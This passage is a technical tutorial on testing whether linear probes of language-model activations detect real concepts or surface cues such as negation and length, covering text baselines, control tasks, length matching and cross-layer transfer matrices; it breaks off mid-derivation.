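# Testing Whether a Probe Reads Meaning or Surface Cues: Transfer Between Layers, Control Tasks and Selectivity

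## What a probe measures and how a surface cue can mislead it

A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a language model and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, whether a sentence is true, or whether a speaker is lying. Researchers train probes because the internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. A probe that predicts a property well suggests that the numbers contain it, but the probe may be using a surface cue that happens to match the labels. If the false sentences in the training data are longer than the true ones, for example, a probe can score well by detecting length instead of truth. Interpretability researchers use several tests to distinguish these cases, including applying a probe trained on one layer of the model to another layer.

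### Layers, activations and token position

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for a token the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Every layer adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer ℓ the stream is a plain sum:

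h(ℓ) = h(0) + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

Here h(0) is the token's vector before any layer has acted, and h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each producing an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations.

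A probe usually needs one vector per text, which means choosing one token's vector or pooling the vectors of several. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the last token, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. The paper's sentences all end in a full stop, so the vector it studies is always that of a full stop. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares the last token with the mean, the maximum and a weighted sum over all tokens. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the scores of the individual tokens, which for a linear probe is equivalent to scoring the average activation.

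Pooling matters when length is the suspected cue. The largest of twenty token scores tends to exceed the largest of ten even if the scores are random, so a score pooled by maximum tends to rise with length. A direction fitted at one token position may also work less well at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token separated the classes less well when applied to every token and pooled by maximum. Comparisons between layers therefore need to use the same position, or the effect of changing position will look like an effect of depth.

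### The linear probe

Most of the work discussed here uses linear probes. Poulis and colleagues write theirs as

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the activation of a sentence at the chosen layer, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and w is a vector as long as h. Training adjusts w and leaves the language model alone. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe scores a sentence by how far its activation lies along that direction. Poulis and colleagues fit a separate w at each layer and call it the truth direction of that layer. They grade it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the sentences the wrong way round.

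The term "probe" and the practice of fitting one at every layer go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image models and compared their probes to thermometers. Others had trained similar classifiers on word vectors a year earlier, as Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers*. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, even though processing cannot add information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio explained this with the example of a picture of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information in the picture but would not help a person in danger recognize the lion. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information, rather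 than whether the information is present.

They also reported that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights alone cut probe error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained. So part of any probe's score comes from the input and from the probe itself.

### A truth probe with a cue in its data

Suppose someone wants to train a truth probe and writes 1,000 sentences about cities, half of them true. The quickest way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one, so 300 of the false sentences look like "The city of Paris is not in France". The other 200 name the wrong country. Only 50 of the true sentences contain "not", as in "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Each "not" adds a word, so the false sentences are also longer on average. The rule "false if it contains *not*" classifies 750 of the 1,000 sentences correctly without any knowledge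 of geography.

In a simplified picture, the activation has one component along a direction u, which is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and another along a perpendicular direction v, which is +1 for sentences with "not" and −1 for the rest, plus some noise. Both components help to predict the label, so a probe trained on such data settles on a mixture, w = a·u − b·v, with a and b positive. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true and contains "not", so apart from noise it scores a − b. If b is larger than a, the probe misclassifies it, along with the other true negated sentences and the 200 false sentences that lack a "not". The probe's accuracy is then about 75%, which a reader could easily take as evidence that the model represents truth, if only roughly. If every false sentence had been made by negation and no true sentence had, the same probe would score close to 100%.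 At a layer where the model has processed the word "not" but has not yet retrieved where Paris is, the activation has no u component, so w can only point along v.

Cues like this are common in real data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examines two large datasets in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Cues left by the people who wrote the examples, such as word choice and sentence length, were enough to correctly classify more than half of one dataset and about two thirds of the other. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) mention an even closer precedent from SICK, a third dataset of this type, where checking for negation words alone gives good accuracy.

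### Why a probe can be accurate without the claimed concept

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score has no scale of its own, and that the same number can be much stronger evidence on some data than on other data. Three other explanations of a score compete with "the model represents truth", or at least with what people usually want to conclude from the score.

A probe may have memorised its training labels. With 4,096 adjustable weights and fewer training sentences than that, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements would be meaningless in that situation. Testing on held-out sentences can detect a probe that has only memorised individual sentences, but it doesn't catch all memorisation. If the same cities appear in the training half and the test half, the probe can store an answer for each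 city and still do well on sentences it has never seen. A control task checks for this by keeping the inputs and randomising the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The second explanation is that the probe uses a shortcut, as in the Paris example. This requires no memorising, and a random-label control will not expose it, because the cue predicts the label in both halves of the data. Belinkov notes in a review that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for the task it represents. It helps to measure how well the cue alone predicts the label, or to test the probe on sentences where the cue and label disagree. Comparing layers is another proposed check.

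Finally, a model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models whose task required it. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers need to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Such experiments have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted probes and removed the directions they found. Removing a property with a high probe score did not reliably cause a large drop in performance. In another, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a model's activations,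 and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Even if a truth probe passed every test for shortcuts, that would not show whether truth influences what the model writes.

### Surface early, meaning late: the history of a premise

The idea that depth could separate a surface cue from a concept rests on an older finding about which layers hold which kinds of information. The terms for those kinds come from Conneau and colleagues, who built ten classification tasks for testing sentence vectors. They labelled two of the tasks "surface information" because looking at the words is enough to solve them. One is to identify which of six length ranges a sentence falls into, and the other is to identify which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. The other eight tasks concern syntax, such as spotting two swapped neighbouring words, or semantics, such as identifying the tense of the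 main verb, though Conneau and colleagues conceded that the line between syntax and semantics was somewhat arbitrary.

They tested whole encoders, not individual layers. They noticed that as a translation model trained, sentence length became harder and harder to predict from its sentence vectors, and they suggested that a model tends to lose this superficial feature as it captures deeper ones. Predictions of word content, however, kept improving throughout training.

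A year later, in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) ran the ten tasks on each of the twelve layers of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in masked words. They concluded that the bottom layers encode surface features, the middle layers syntactic features and the top layers semantic features. The table gives their accuracies, in percent, for six tasks at five layers.

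| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| Word content | Surface | 24.9 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Syntactic | 50.3 | 64.9 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense of main verb | Semantic | 82.2 | 86.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 53.9 | 59.3 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
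| Replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 55.8 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 65.2 |

Sentence length is the clearest case. Probe accuracy peaks at layer 3 and falls to 69.5% by layer 12, which is 21.4 points below the same network with random weights, so training has made length harder to extract. Length is still partly recoverable from BERT's top layer, since always guessing the same length range would score only 20%. Accuracy on word content starts low, probably because Jawahar and colleagues used the vector of a summary token placed before the text, and one layer gives that token only a single step of input from the words.

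*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) questioned the semantic half of the claim early on, calling the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task peaked at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then declined. The declines are modest (about four points for swapped clauses), so "late" in this data is better understood as the upper half of the model than as the last layer.

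Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar ordering with a different method. They added BERT's layers to their probes' input one at a time and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. They also let a probe learn its own weighting of all the layers. Parts of speech came first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *Derivational Probing* (2025) also found that BERT builds local structure before global structure. But Tenney and colleagues compared syntax with semantics and included no task like sentence length, so the "surface early" half of the premise depends heavily on two tasks from Jawahar and colleagues.

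Tenney and colleagues also found semantic information spread across nearly the whole network. For many tasks the biggest gains came in the first seven of 24 layers, which they attributed to "heuristic shortcuts", because many examples can be guessed from shallow statistics. An early layer can therefore score high on a label about meaning for reasons that have little to do with meaning. All of these layer-by-layer results come from BERT, so it takes newer experiments to show whether the same order holds in the much larger text-generating models that people now probe.

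### What the premise predicts for a probe

If the premise holds, we can test a probe by cross-layer transfer, which uses the direction w trained at layer ℓ, unchanged, to score the activations of another layer m. The score is w(ℓ) · h(m). A probe that detects "not" or sentence length should already work on the first few layers and weaken in later ones, where the cue has faded, whereas a probe that detects truth should fail on the early layers, where the model has not yet computed the answer, and work from the middle onwards. Poulis and colleagues give a related warning that truth directions from early layers may reflect features such as negation, so studying a single layer can mislead.

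The prediction depends on two conditions. The model has to represent the cue and the meaning at different depths, and each has to keep roughly the same direction from one layer to the next. If the directions change too much, a transferred probe will fail whether it has found the cue or the meaning. The additive residual stream is a good reason to expect stable directions, but it is also a reason to doubt that the cue and the meaning are at different depths. If what layer 3 adds about the word "not" stays in the sum until something removes it, a probe for "not" may work just as well at layer 30.

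## Measuring what the surface cues predict on their own

To check for shortcuts before comparing layers, the researcher keeps the same sentences, labels and train-test split and fits a second classifier that receives only the suspected cue. The probe then has to beat that classifier's score instead of 50%. In the data about cities, the rule "false if it contains *not*" classifies 75% of the sentences correctly, so a probe that scores 76% is barely better than the rule.

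Under the formal requirement in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe counts as evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it beats both the majority class (always giving the most common label) and a classifier fitted to the text of the prompt. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a word-based baseline by at least 10 percentage points. That margin is a convention, and on a test set of 100 sentences, a 10-point gap can still be due to chance.

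### Length and word counts

The simplest baseline is a logistic regression on the length of the text. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used it as a baseline for a probe that detects claims with specious methodology. These claims were systematically shorter than the plausible ones in all three domains of the data, and length alone reached an AUROC of 0.81. If a probe beats this baseline, length can't fully explain its performance, but other surface cues still might, so researchers often add more features that a program can count or check. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes the numbers of capitalized words, digits and commas, whether the text mentions a year, and whether it ends in a question mark.

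A bag of words goes further. It represents a text by how often each word occurs, ignoring order. Most of the studies here weight the counts by a scheme called TF-IDF, which in its basic form is

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

so that a word found in nearly every text counts for little. A logistic regression on these weights gives each word a fixed contribution and adds the contributions up. It can learn that "not" goes with false sentences. It can't learn that "Paris" goes with "France", because "France" contributes the same amount whatever city comes before it. N-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words or characters, repair a little of this by treating a phrase such as "not in" as a unit, but they miss anything that depends on words far apart.

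How well these counts predict a label varies a great deal with the label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) fitted TF-IDF classifiers on single words and word pairs. They reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), where slurs and stock phrases reveal the label. For sentiment they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified the steps in models' written reasoning by type, and its probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. The text-only classifier did slightly better only on steps that split a problem into parts, because models introduce those steps with stereotyped phrases.

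### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder is a separate neural network that turns a text into one vector, usually for search. A logistic regression on that vector is a much stronger baseline than word counts, since the encoder picks up synonyms and some word order. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) predicted which of several state-of-mind tiers a text belonged to. Word counts got 47% right, layer 24 of the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 62%, and the best encoder got 73%. The encoder may well be capturing meaning too, so its higher score doesn't show that Qwen's layer contains only surface cues. The comparison suggests that the tiers are easy to predict from any good representation of the text, so the probe's result isn't specific to Qwen.

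### Text baselines on misleading queries

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared a probe with all of these text baselines, first on ordinary queries and then on queries with misleading wording. They wanted to know whether a model's activations show what a request will require before the model starts to answer. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information (source), whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison (transformation), and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking (world effect). These three yes-or-no axes give eight classes. For each axis they trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, using 1,600 queries with 200 per class, and chose the layer on separate validation data. Picking the best of 32 layers on the test set would have favoured the probe over a baseline that has only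 one score.

The main test had 920 queries. Choo and colleagues also made a conflict set of 220 queries, each worded to suggest the wrong answer on one axis. One query states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the question. The table gives accuracies in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A joint score requires all three axes to be right, and random guessing would score 12.5%. Each of the last three columns covers only the queries worded to mislead on that column's axis.

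| Classifier | Main test, joint | Misleading, joint | Source | Transformation | World effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.26 | 38.64 | 61.04 | 44.29 | 79.45 |
| N-grams | 85.98 | 35.91 | 64.94 | 44.29 | 76.71 |
| Sentence encoder (E5) | 84.13 | 37.27 | 55.84 | 55.71 | 75.34 |
| Probe | 94.02 | 60.45 | 72.73 | 67.14 | 97.26 |

On the main test, word counts alone come within 11 points of the probe. On the misleading queries, the gap doubles to about 22 points, which is good evidence that the activations contain something the baselines lack. But the probe's own score falls by more than 33 points. A probe that responded only to what a request requires should lose little when the wording changes, so this one probably relies considerably on wording. Some of the fall may be due to style instead, since GPT-5 wrote the misleading queries and their style may differ from that of the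 training data.

The loss also varied widely between probes. On the main test, all three scored between 97% and 99%. On the misleading queries, the world-effect probe hardly moved, while the source probe fell to 73% and the transformation probe to 67%. Choo and colleagues assigned the world-effect label strictly by the explicit verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user plainly means to book one. A probe for certain verbs would therefore be correct on that axis, and its 97% is little evidence of abstract understanding. The transformation probe, which lost the most, came from layer 7, the earliest of the three chosen layers. This is consistent with the idea that early layers favour surface cues, but a single case is weak support.

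### Layer 0 and the effect of pooling

A probe at layer 0 of the language model provides another baseline. At that layer, each token's vector comes from a fixed lookup table and no information has moved between tokens, so the probe measures how well the tokens alone predict the label. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *What are They Thinking?* that the strength of this baseline depends almost entirely on pooling.

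They trained probes for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To keep sentence structure from revealing the label, they took passages of one to three sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two texts modeled on each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, the first text has a character announce that he aims to reach a million followers, and the second has a character say that the followers need to see something. The ambition dataset had 11,854 texts. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the final token at layer 0 scored close to 50%, as expected, because the final token is often a punctuation mark. When they averaged the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens instead, accuracy for ambition rose to 87%.

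The arithmetic explains the jump. Write e(x) for the vector that the table holds for token x. A linear probe with weights w then scores the average of N tokens as

w · average = (1/N) × [w · e(x₁) + w · e(x₂) + … + w · e(x_N)]

A token has the same vector wherever it occurs, so w · e(x) is a fixed score for that token, and the text's score is the mean of its tokens' scores. Shuffling the words would not change that mean. The probe is therefore a bag-of-words model, except that related words tend to have similar vectors, so it can give a sensible score to a word missing from its training texts. The average also still carries some information about length, because a single full stop makes up a tenth of it in a ten-token sentence and a twentieth in a twenty-token sentence.

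Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran both versions on the same 4,000 short descriptions of situations, labelled with ten emotions. TF-IDF scored 54.6% and the averaged layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B scored 54.5%, where chance is 10%. Their best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6%, so the words alone were enough to get most of the probe's accuracy above chance. TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe at telling "afraid" from "terrified".

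A researcher who probes the final token should still run the averaged version of layer 0. The final-token version is near chance almost by design, so beating it shows only that some information has reached the last position, and that information could be about which words came earlier. For ambition, final-token probes reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32, about 40 points above the final token at layer 0 but only 4 or 5 points above the layer 0 average.

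Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the model still does more than collect words. They wrote 32-sentence stories in which the concept appears in only two sentences. The output of a final-token probe at layer 13 rose in those two sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens missed them because the other sentences diluted the signal. This shows that word averages fail on long texts, but the final-token probe could still be responding to the vocabulary of the most recent sentence rather than to ambition itself.

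### An untrained model of the same shape

Another baseline replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the procedure. Belinkov notes that several groups have found a good deal of decodable information in these random features. This happens because texts with similar words have similar input vectors, and random layers preserve some of that similarity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives this explanation for the above-chance scores of its untrained models.

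*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher trains probes on B random versions of the model and computes

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper averaged BERT's token vectors over each of 1,000 film-review texts and probed for sentiment. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. When the probe was for parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third experiment, the paper kept the trained embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomized only the layers above them. A linear probe for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variation at layer 0 and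 38% after the random layers, so the embeddings of the place names already contained much of the location information.

Results differ for labels that require real computation. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), where the model has to follow a chain of steps through a permutation, probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance. At the other extreme, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, and probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could produce useful molecules, so training had clearly taught it something, but the probe scores barely reflected this.

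If a probe beats this baseline, training has made the label easier to extract. The probe may still be using a shortcut, since training can also make the word "not" easier to extract.

### Matching the classes for length

Instead of measuring a cue, a researcher can remove it from the data. For length, the usual method is to match the histograms of the two classes:

1. Count the tokens in every text, using the model's own tokenizer.
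2. Divide the range of lengths into bins and count the texts of each class in each bin.
3. In each bin, keep all the texts of the smaller class and an equally large random sample of the other.
4. Refit the length-only classifier on what remains. If it still beats chance, use narrower bins.
5. Retrain the probe on the matched data and test it on matched data.

Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false sentences.

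| Length in tokens | True | False | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 8–10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 11–13 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

Before matching, calling the short sentences true and the long ones false, and guessing in the middle bin, gives the right answer 75% of the time. After matching, the same strategy is right 50% of the time. Matching discards half the data, leaving 50 sentences in each class.

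Matching can discard much more data than this. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared mathematics problems, which are long, with trivia questions, which are short. Pairing texts of nearly identical length left only 20 examples, so the paper matched them by length bins instead. The two groups still differed in vocabulary and subject. Matching on several cues at once leaves even fewer examples in each bin, because four cues with five bins each make 625 combinations, many of them empty. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) matches tokens on frequency, length and several other properties, and relaxes the match when a bin is empty.

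Another option is to keep all the data and remove length from the activations. *Trust, but Don't Verify* fitted a linear regression that predicts length from the activation, then deleted every activation's component along the regression's direction. The probe's AUROC on new domains fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The remaining 0.79 can't come from that direction, but it could come from a nonlinear encoding of length or from another cue. The 0.13 drop doesn't measure how much the probe relied on length, because the deleted direction may also have carried some of the concept.

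In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested how much probes relied on wording when predicting the strength of evidence for a medical claim. The probes had a median AUROC of 0.72 across 22 models. He checked whether they still ranked claims correctly in matched pairs with different evidence grades but nearly identical words, where a bag-of-words model is at chance by construction. From this and other controls, he concluded that the signal was largely lexical.

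### What a win or a tie can show

A probe can beat the cue baseline and still use the cue. In the simplified picture of the city data, the probe's weights are w = a·u − b·v, where u is the direction for truth and v is the direction for "not". If a is slightly larger than b and there is no noise, the probe classifies all 1,000 sentences correctly, compared with 75% for the baseline, but it still subtracts b from the score of every sentence that contains "not". On harder sentences, where the truth component is weaker, the same weights would produce the same mistakes as the cue baseline.

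The probe may also use a cue that no baseline includes. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an example from data in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They added one code word to each sentence and chose the words so that only the pair identified the label. A with B meant that the second sentence follows from the first, A with F meant that it contradicts the first, and A with D meant neither. A classifier given either sentence alone can only guess, although the two code words together reveal the label. A linear bag-of-words model would learn nothing from the code words either, because each one occurs equally often with every label. The problem also exists in real data, where a classifier given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised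 this to 74.6%.

A high baseline shows that a cue exists, but it takes a further test to show that the probe relies on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about models in general.

A tie, or even a loss, doesn't show that the concept is absent. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a layer that encodes the part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Such words are fairly rare, so the layer would score below a baseline that knows just the identity of each word, yet it would contain exactly what that baseline lacks. Their remedy is to give the probe both sources at once and measure

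gain = score(baseline features + activation) − score(baseline features alone)

With layer 0 as the baseline, the conditional measure showed that in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network than the part already available at layer 0. The ordinary comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information in general fades in the later layers, but only the part available at layer 0 does.

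A positive gain means the activation carries predictive information beyond the chosen cue, which may come from the concept or from a second cue. A gain of zero is ambiguous when the cue predicts the label perfectly. If every false sentence about a city contained "not" and no true one did, the baseline would score 100% and the activation could not improve on it, even if the model represented truth perfectly.

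## Building a cross-layer transfer matrix

Unlike text baselines, which test a probe at one layer, a transfer matrix compares layers. Each row represents a probe trained at one layer, each column represents the layer the test activations come from, and each cell gives the probe's score on those activations. For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has 1,024 cells. The usual curve of probe accuracy by layer shows only the 32 on the diagonal, where each probe is tested at the layer it was trained on.

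### Origins in brain research

The method comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014) described it in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* for sensor recordings of brain activity, taken many times a second while a person hears a sound or looks at a picture. They train a classifier on the sensor readings from each moment, test it on the readings from all the other moments, and call the result a temporal generalization matrix.

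Simulations of several kinds of brain process show what the matrix adds. A process that stays active produces a square block of high scores, because a classifier trained at any moment works at all the others. A chain of brief processes produces a narrow band along the diagonal. Both have the same scores on the diagonal, so a researcher who trains and tests at each moment separately can't tell them apart. In a real experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or differed. Classifiers could detect the odd sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each worked only near its own moment, which suggests that the brain went through a series of different patterns.

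In a transformer, layers replace moments and the coordinates of the residual stream replace sensors. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already applied the matrix to an older type of language model that reads a sentence word by word and updates a memory. They trained a classifier to distinguish singular from plural at each word from the subject to the verb and tested it at the other words. They then built a second matrix across the components of the model's two layers. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied the design to transformer layers, using Greek sentences that differ only in word order.

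### The procedure

For a linear probe, the steps are:

1. Choose a token position or pooling rule and use it at every layer.
2. Split the texts into training and test sets, keep related texts in the same set, and use this split at every layer.
3. Run each text through the model once and save its activation at every layer.
4. At each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate over the training texts, and use them to centre and scale that layer's training activations.
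5. Fit one probe per layer, with the same settings throughout.
6. Score every probe on the test texts' activations from every layer, and record the AUROC.
7. Repeat with several random seeds, each giving a new split, and report the mean and spread for each cell.
8. Shuffle the training labels, refit all the probes and rebuild the matrix many times, to see which scores occur by chance.

Building the matrix takes little more computation than a single probe. For 1,000 texts and Llama-3.1-8B, step 3 produces about 131 million numbers, or half a gigabyte, and an ordinary computer can run the remaining steps.

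The reason to expect transfer, derived below, concerns one token's residual stream, but it also applies to an average over the same tokens at every layer. It does not apply to max pooling, because a different token may supply the maximum at each layer. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a widely used software library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, at least for Llama and Qwen models. The last row and column of the matrix can look unusual for this purely technical reason.

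### Keeping test texts unseen

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a sentence often has similar activations at neighbouring layers. A probe that has memorised a sentence at layer 11 may therefore classify it correctly at layer 12. If a researcher drew a fresh split at each layer, with 80% of the texts for training, about 80% of the test texts at one layer would have been training texts at another, and the off-diagonal cells would partly measure memorisation.

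Sentences that share content, such as all the sentences about Paris, belong in the same set, so splitting by sentence isn't enough. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) probes whether a document is relevant to a search query. Within one language, it keeps each query in a single fold, and it uses the same folds to test a probe trained on one language on another. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover a number's value from a model's activations, and held out 100 numbers entirely when they tested the probes at other layers.

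Each seed in step 7 should produce a different split of the data. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given training set, so changing only the seed for the fitting would change almost nothing and make the scores look more stable than they are. Even with different splits, the runs share many texts. Tsatsos used eight folds, any two of which shared six of their seven training groups, and warned that the resulting confidence intervals were too narrow.

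### Normalising the activations

When a probe from layer i scores activations from layer j, the researcher can normalise them in two ways:

training-layer: z = (h(j) − mean(i)) / sd(i)

per-layer: z = (h(j) − mean(j)) / sd(j)

Centring shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't affect AUROC. Scaling can, because it divides each coordinate by a different standard deviation. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at layer 10 and 20 at layer 25, scaling layer 25 with layer 10's statistics gives that coordinate 20 times the spread it had in training, and it may dominate the score. Scaling with layer 25's own statistics restores the original spread.

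Training-layer normalisation keeps the probe as one fixed direction in the residual stream. Tsatsos did the equivalent when he moved probes for harmful requests from one model to another. With per-layer normalisation, the direction in the original coordinates shifts from layer to layer, and the probe gets some unlabelled information about the test layer. The main matrix should therefore use training-layer normalisation. A second matrix with per-layer normalisation is still useful, because a cell that is low in the main matrix but high in the second suggests that some coordinates change scale between the two layers.

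### AUROC or accuracy

Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. If the layers in between add the same amount to every text's score, the ranking doesn't change, but all the scores may fall on one side of the threshold. Accuracy then drops to about 50% on balanced data, although the probe separates the classes as well as before. King and Dehaene recommend AUROC for this reason.

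Accuracy can also hide a reversed ranking. Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained a probe on summary statistics from layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers. It labelled 98.0% of the sentences with standard word order as standard, but also 99.3% of the sentences without it. Its accuracy was 49.3%, close to chance, but its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 across a run of early layers.

Accuracy is still worth reporting if someone plans to use the transferred probe with its old threshold. A threshold can fail on a new dataset even when the layer stays the same. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, depending on the model.

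### One training layer or all but one

A probe trained at a single layer can fit quirks of that layer, and it may then transfer badly even if the property has a stable direction. Štefánik and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the activations of every layer except one and tested them on the layer left out. A direction that works at only one layer helps such a probe little, so training favours directions that many layers share. The probes' accuracy was close to 100% in the middle layers of all six models.

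The all-but-one design tests whether a common direction exists, but it gives only one score per layer, so it can't show which layers resemble each other. A high score can also come from a cue that is present throughout the model. A researcher looking for a change between early and late layers needs the single-layer design, and can use the all-but-one scores as a check when transfer is poor.

### The permutation baseline

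With 50 true and 50 false test sentences, the AUROC of a score unrelated to truth has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.61 is consistent with chance. With 500 of each, the range narrows to about 0.46 to 0.54. Probes trained on shuffled labels can vary more than this, because activations vary mostly along a few directions and a random probe may overlap with one of them. It is therefore safer to measure the baseline with shuffled-label probes than to calculate it from the sample size.

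In each run, the researcher should shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at every layer, because scores at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together and the shuffled matrices should reproduce this pattern.

With 1,024 cells, about 51 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance alone. One remedy is to record the most extreme value in each shuffled matrix and require a real cell to exceed nearly all of them. Another is to test contiguous groups of cells, as Zacharopoulos and colleagues did with 1,000 permutations. Either way, the baseline rules out only chance, so a probe that detects the word "not" would easily beat it on the data about cities.

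### Why a probe transfers at all

The residual stream is a running sum, so for any later layer j,

h(j) = h(i) + output of layer i+1 + … + output of layer j

Let δ(i) be the average activation of the true sentences at layer i minus the average of the false ones. Let Δ be the same difference for the sum of the outputs added between the two layers. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so δ(j) = δ(i) + Δ. A probe w(i) therefore sees this separation between the classes at layer j:

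w(i) · δ(j) = w(i) · δ(i) + w(i) · Δ

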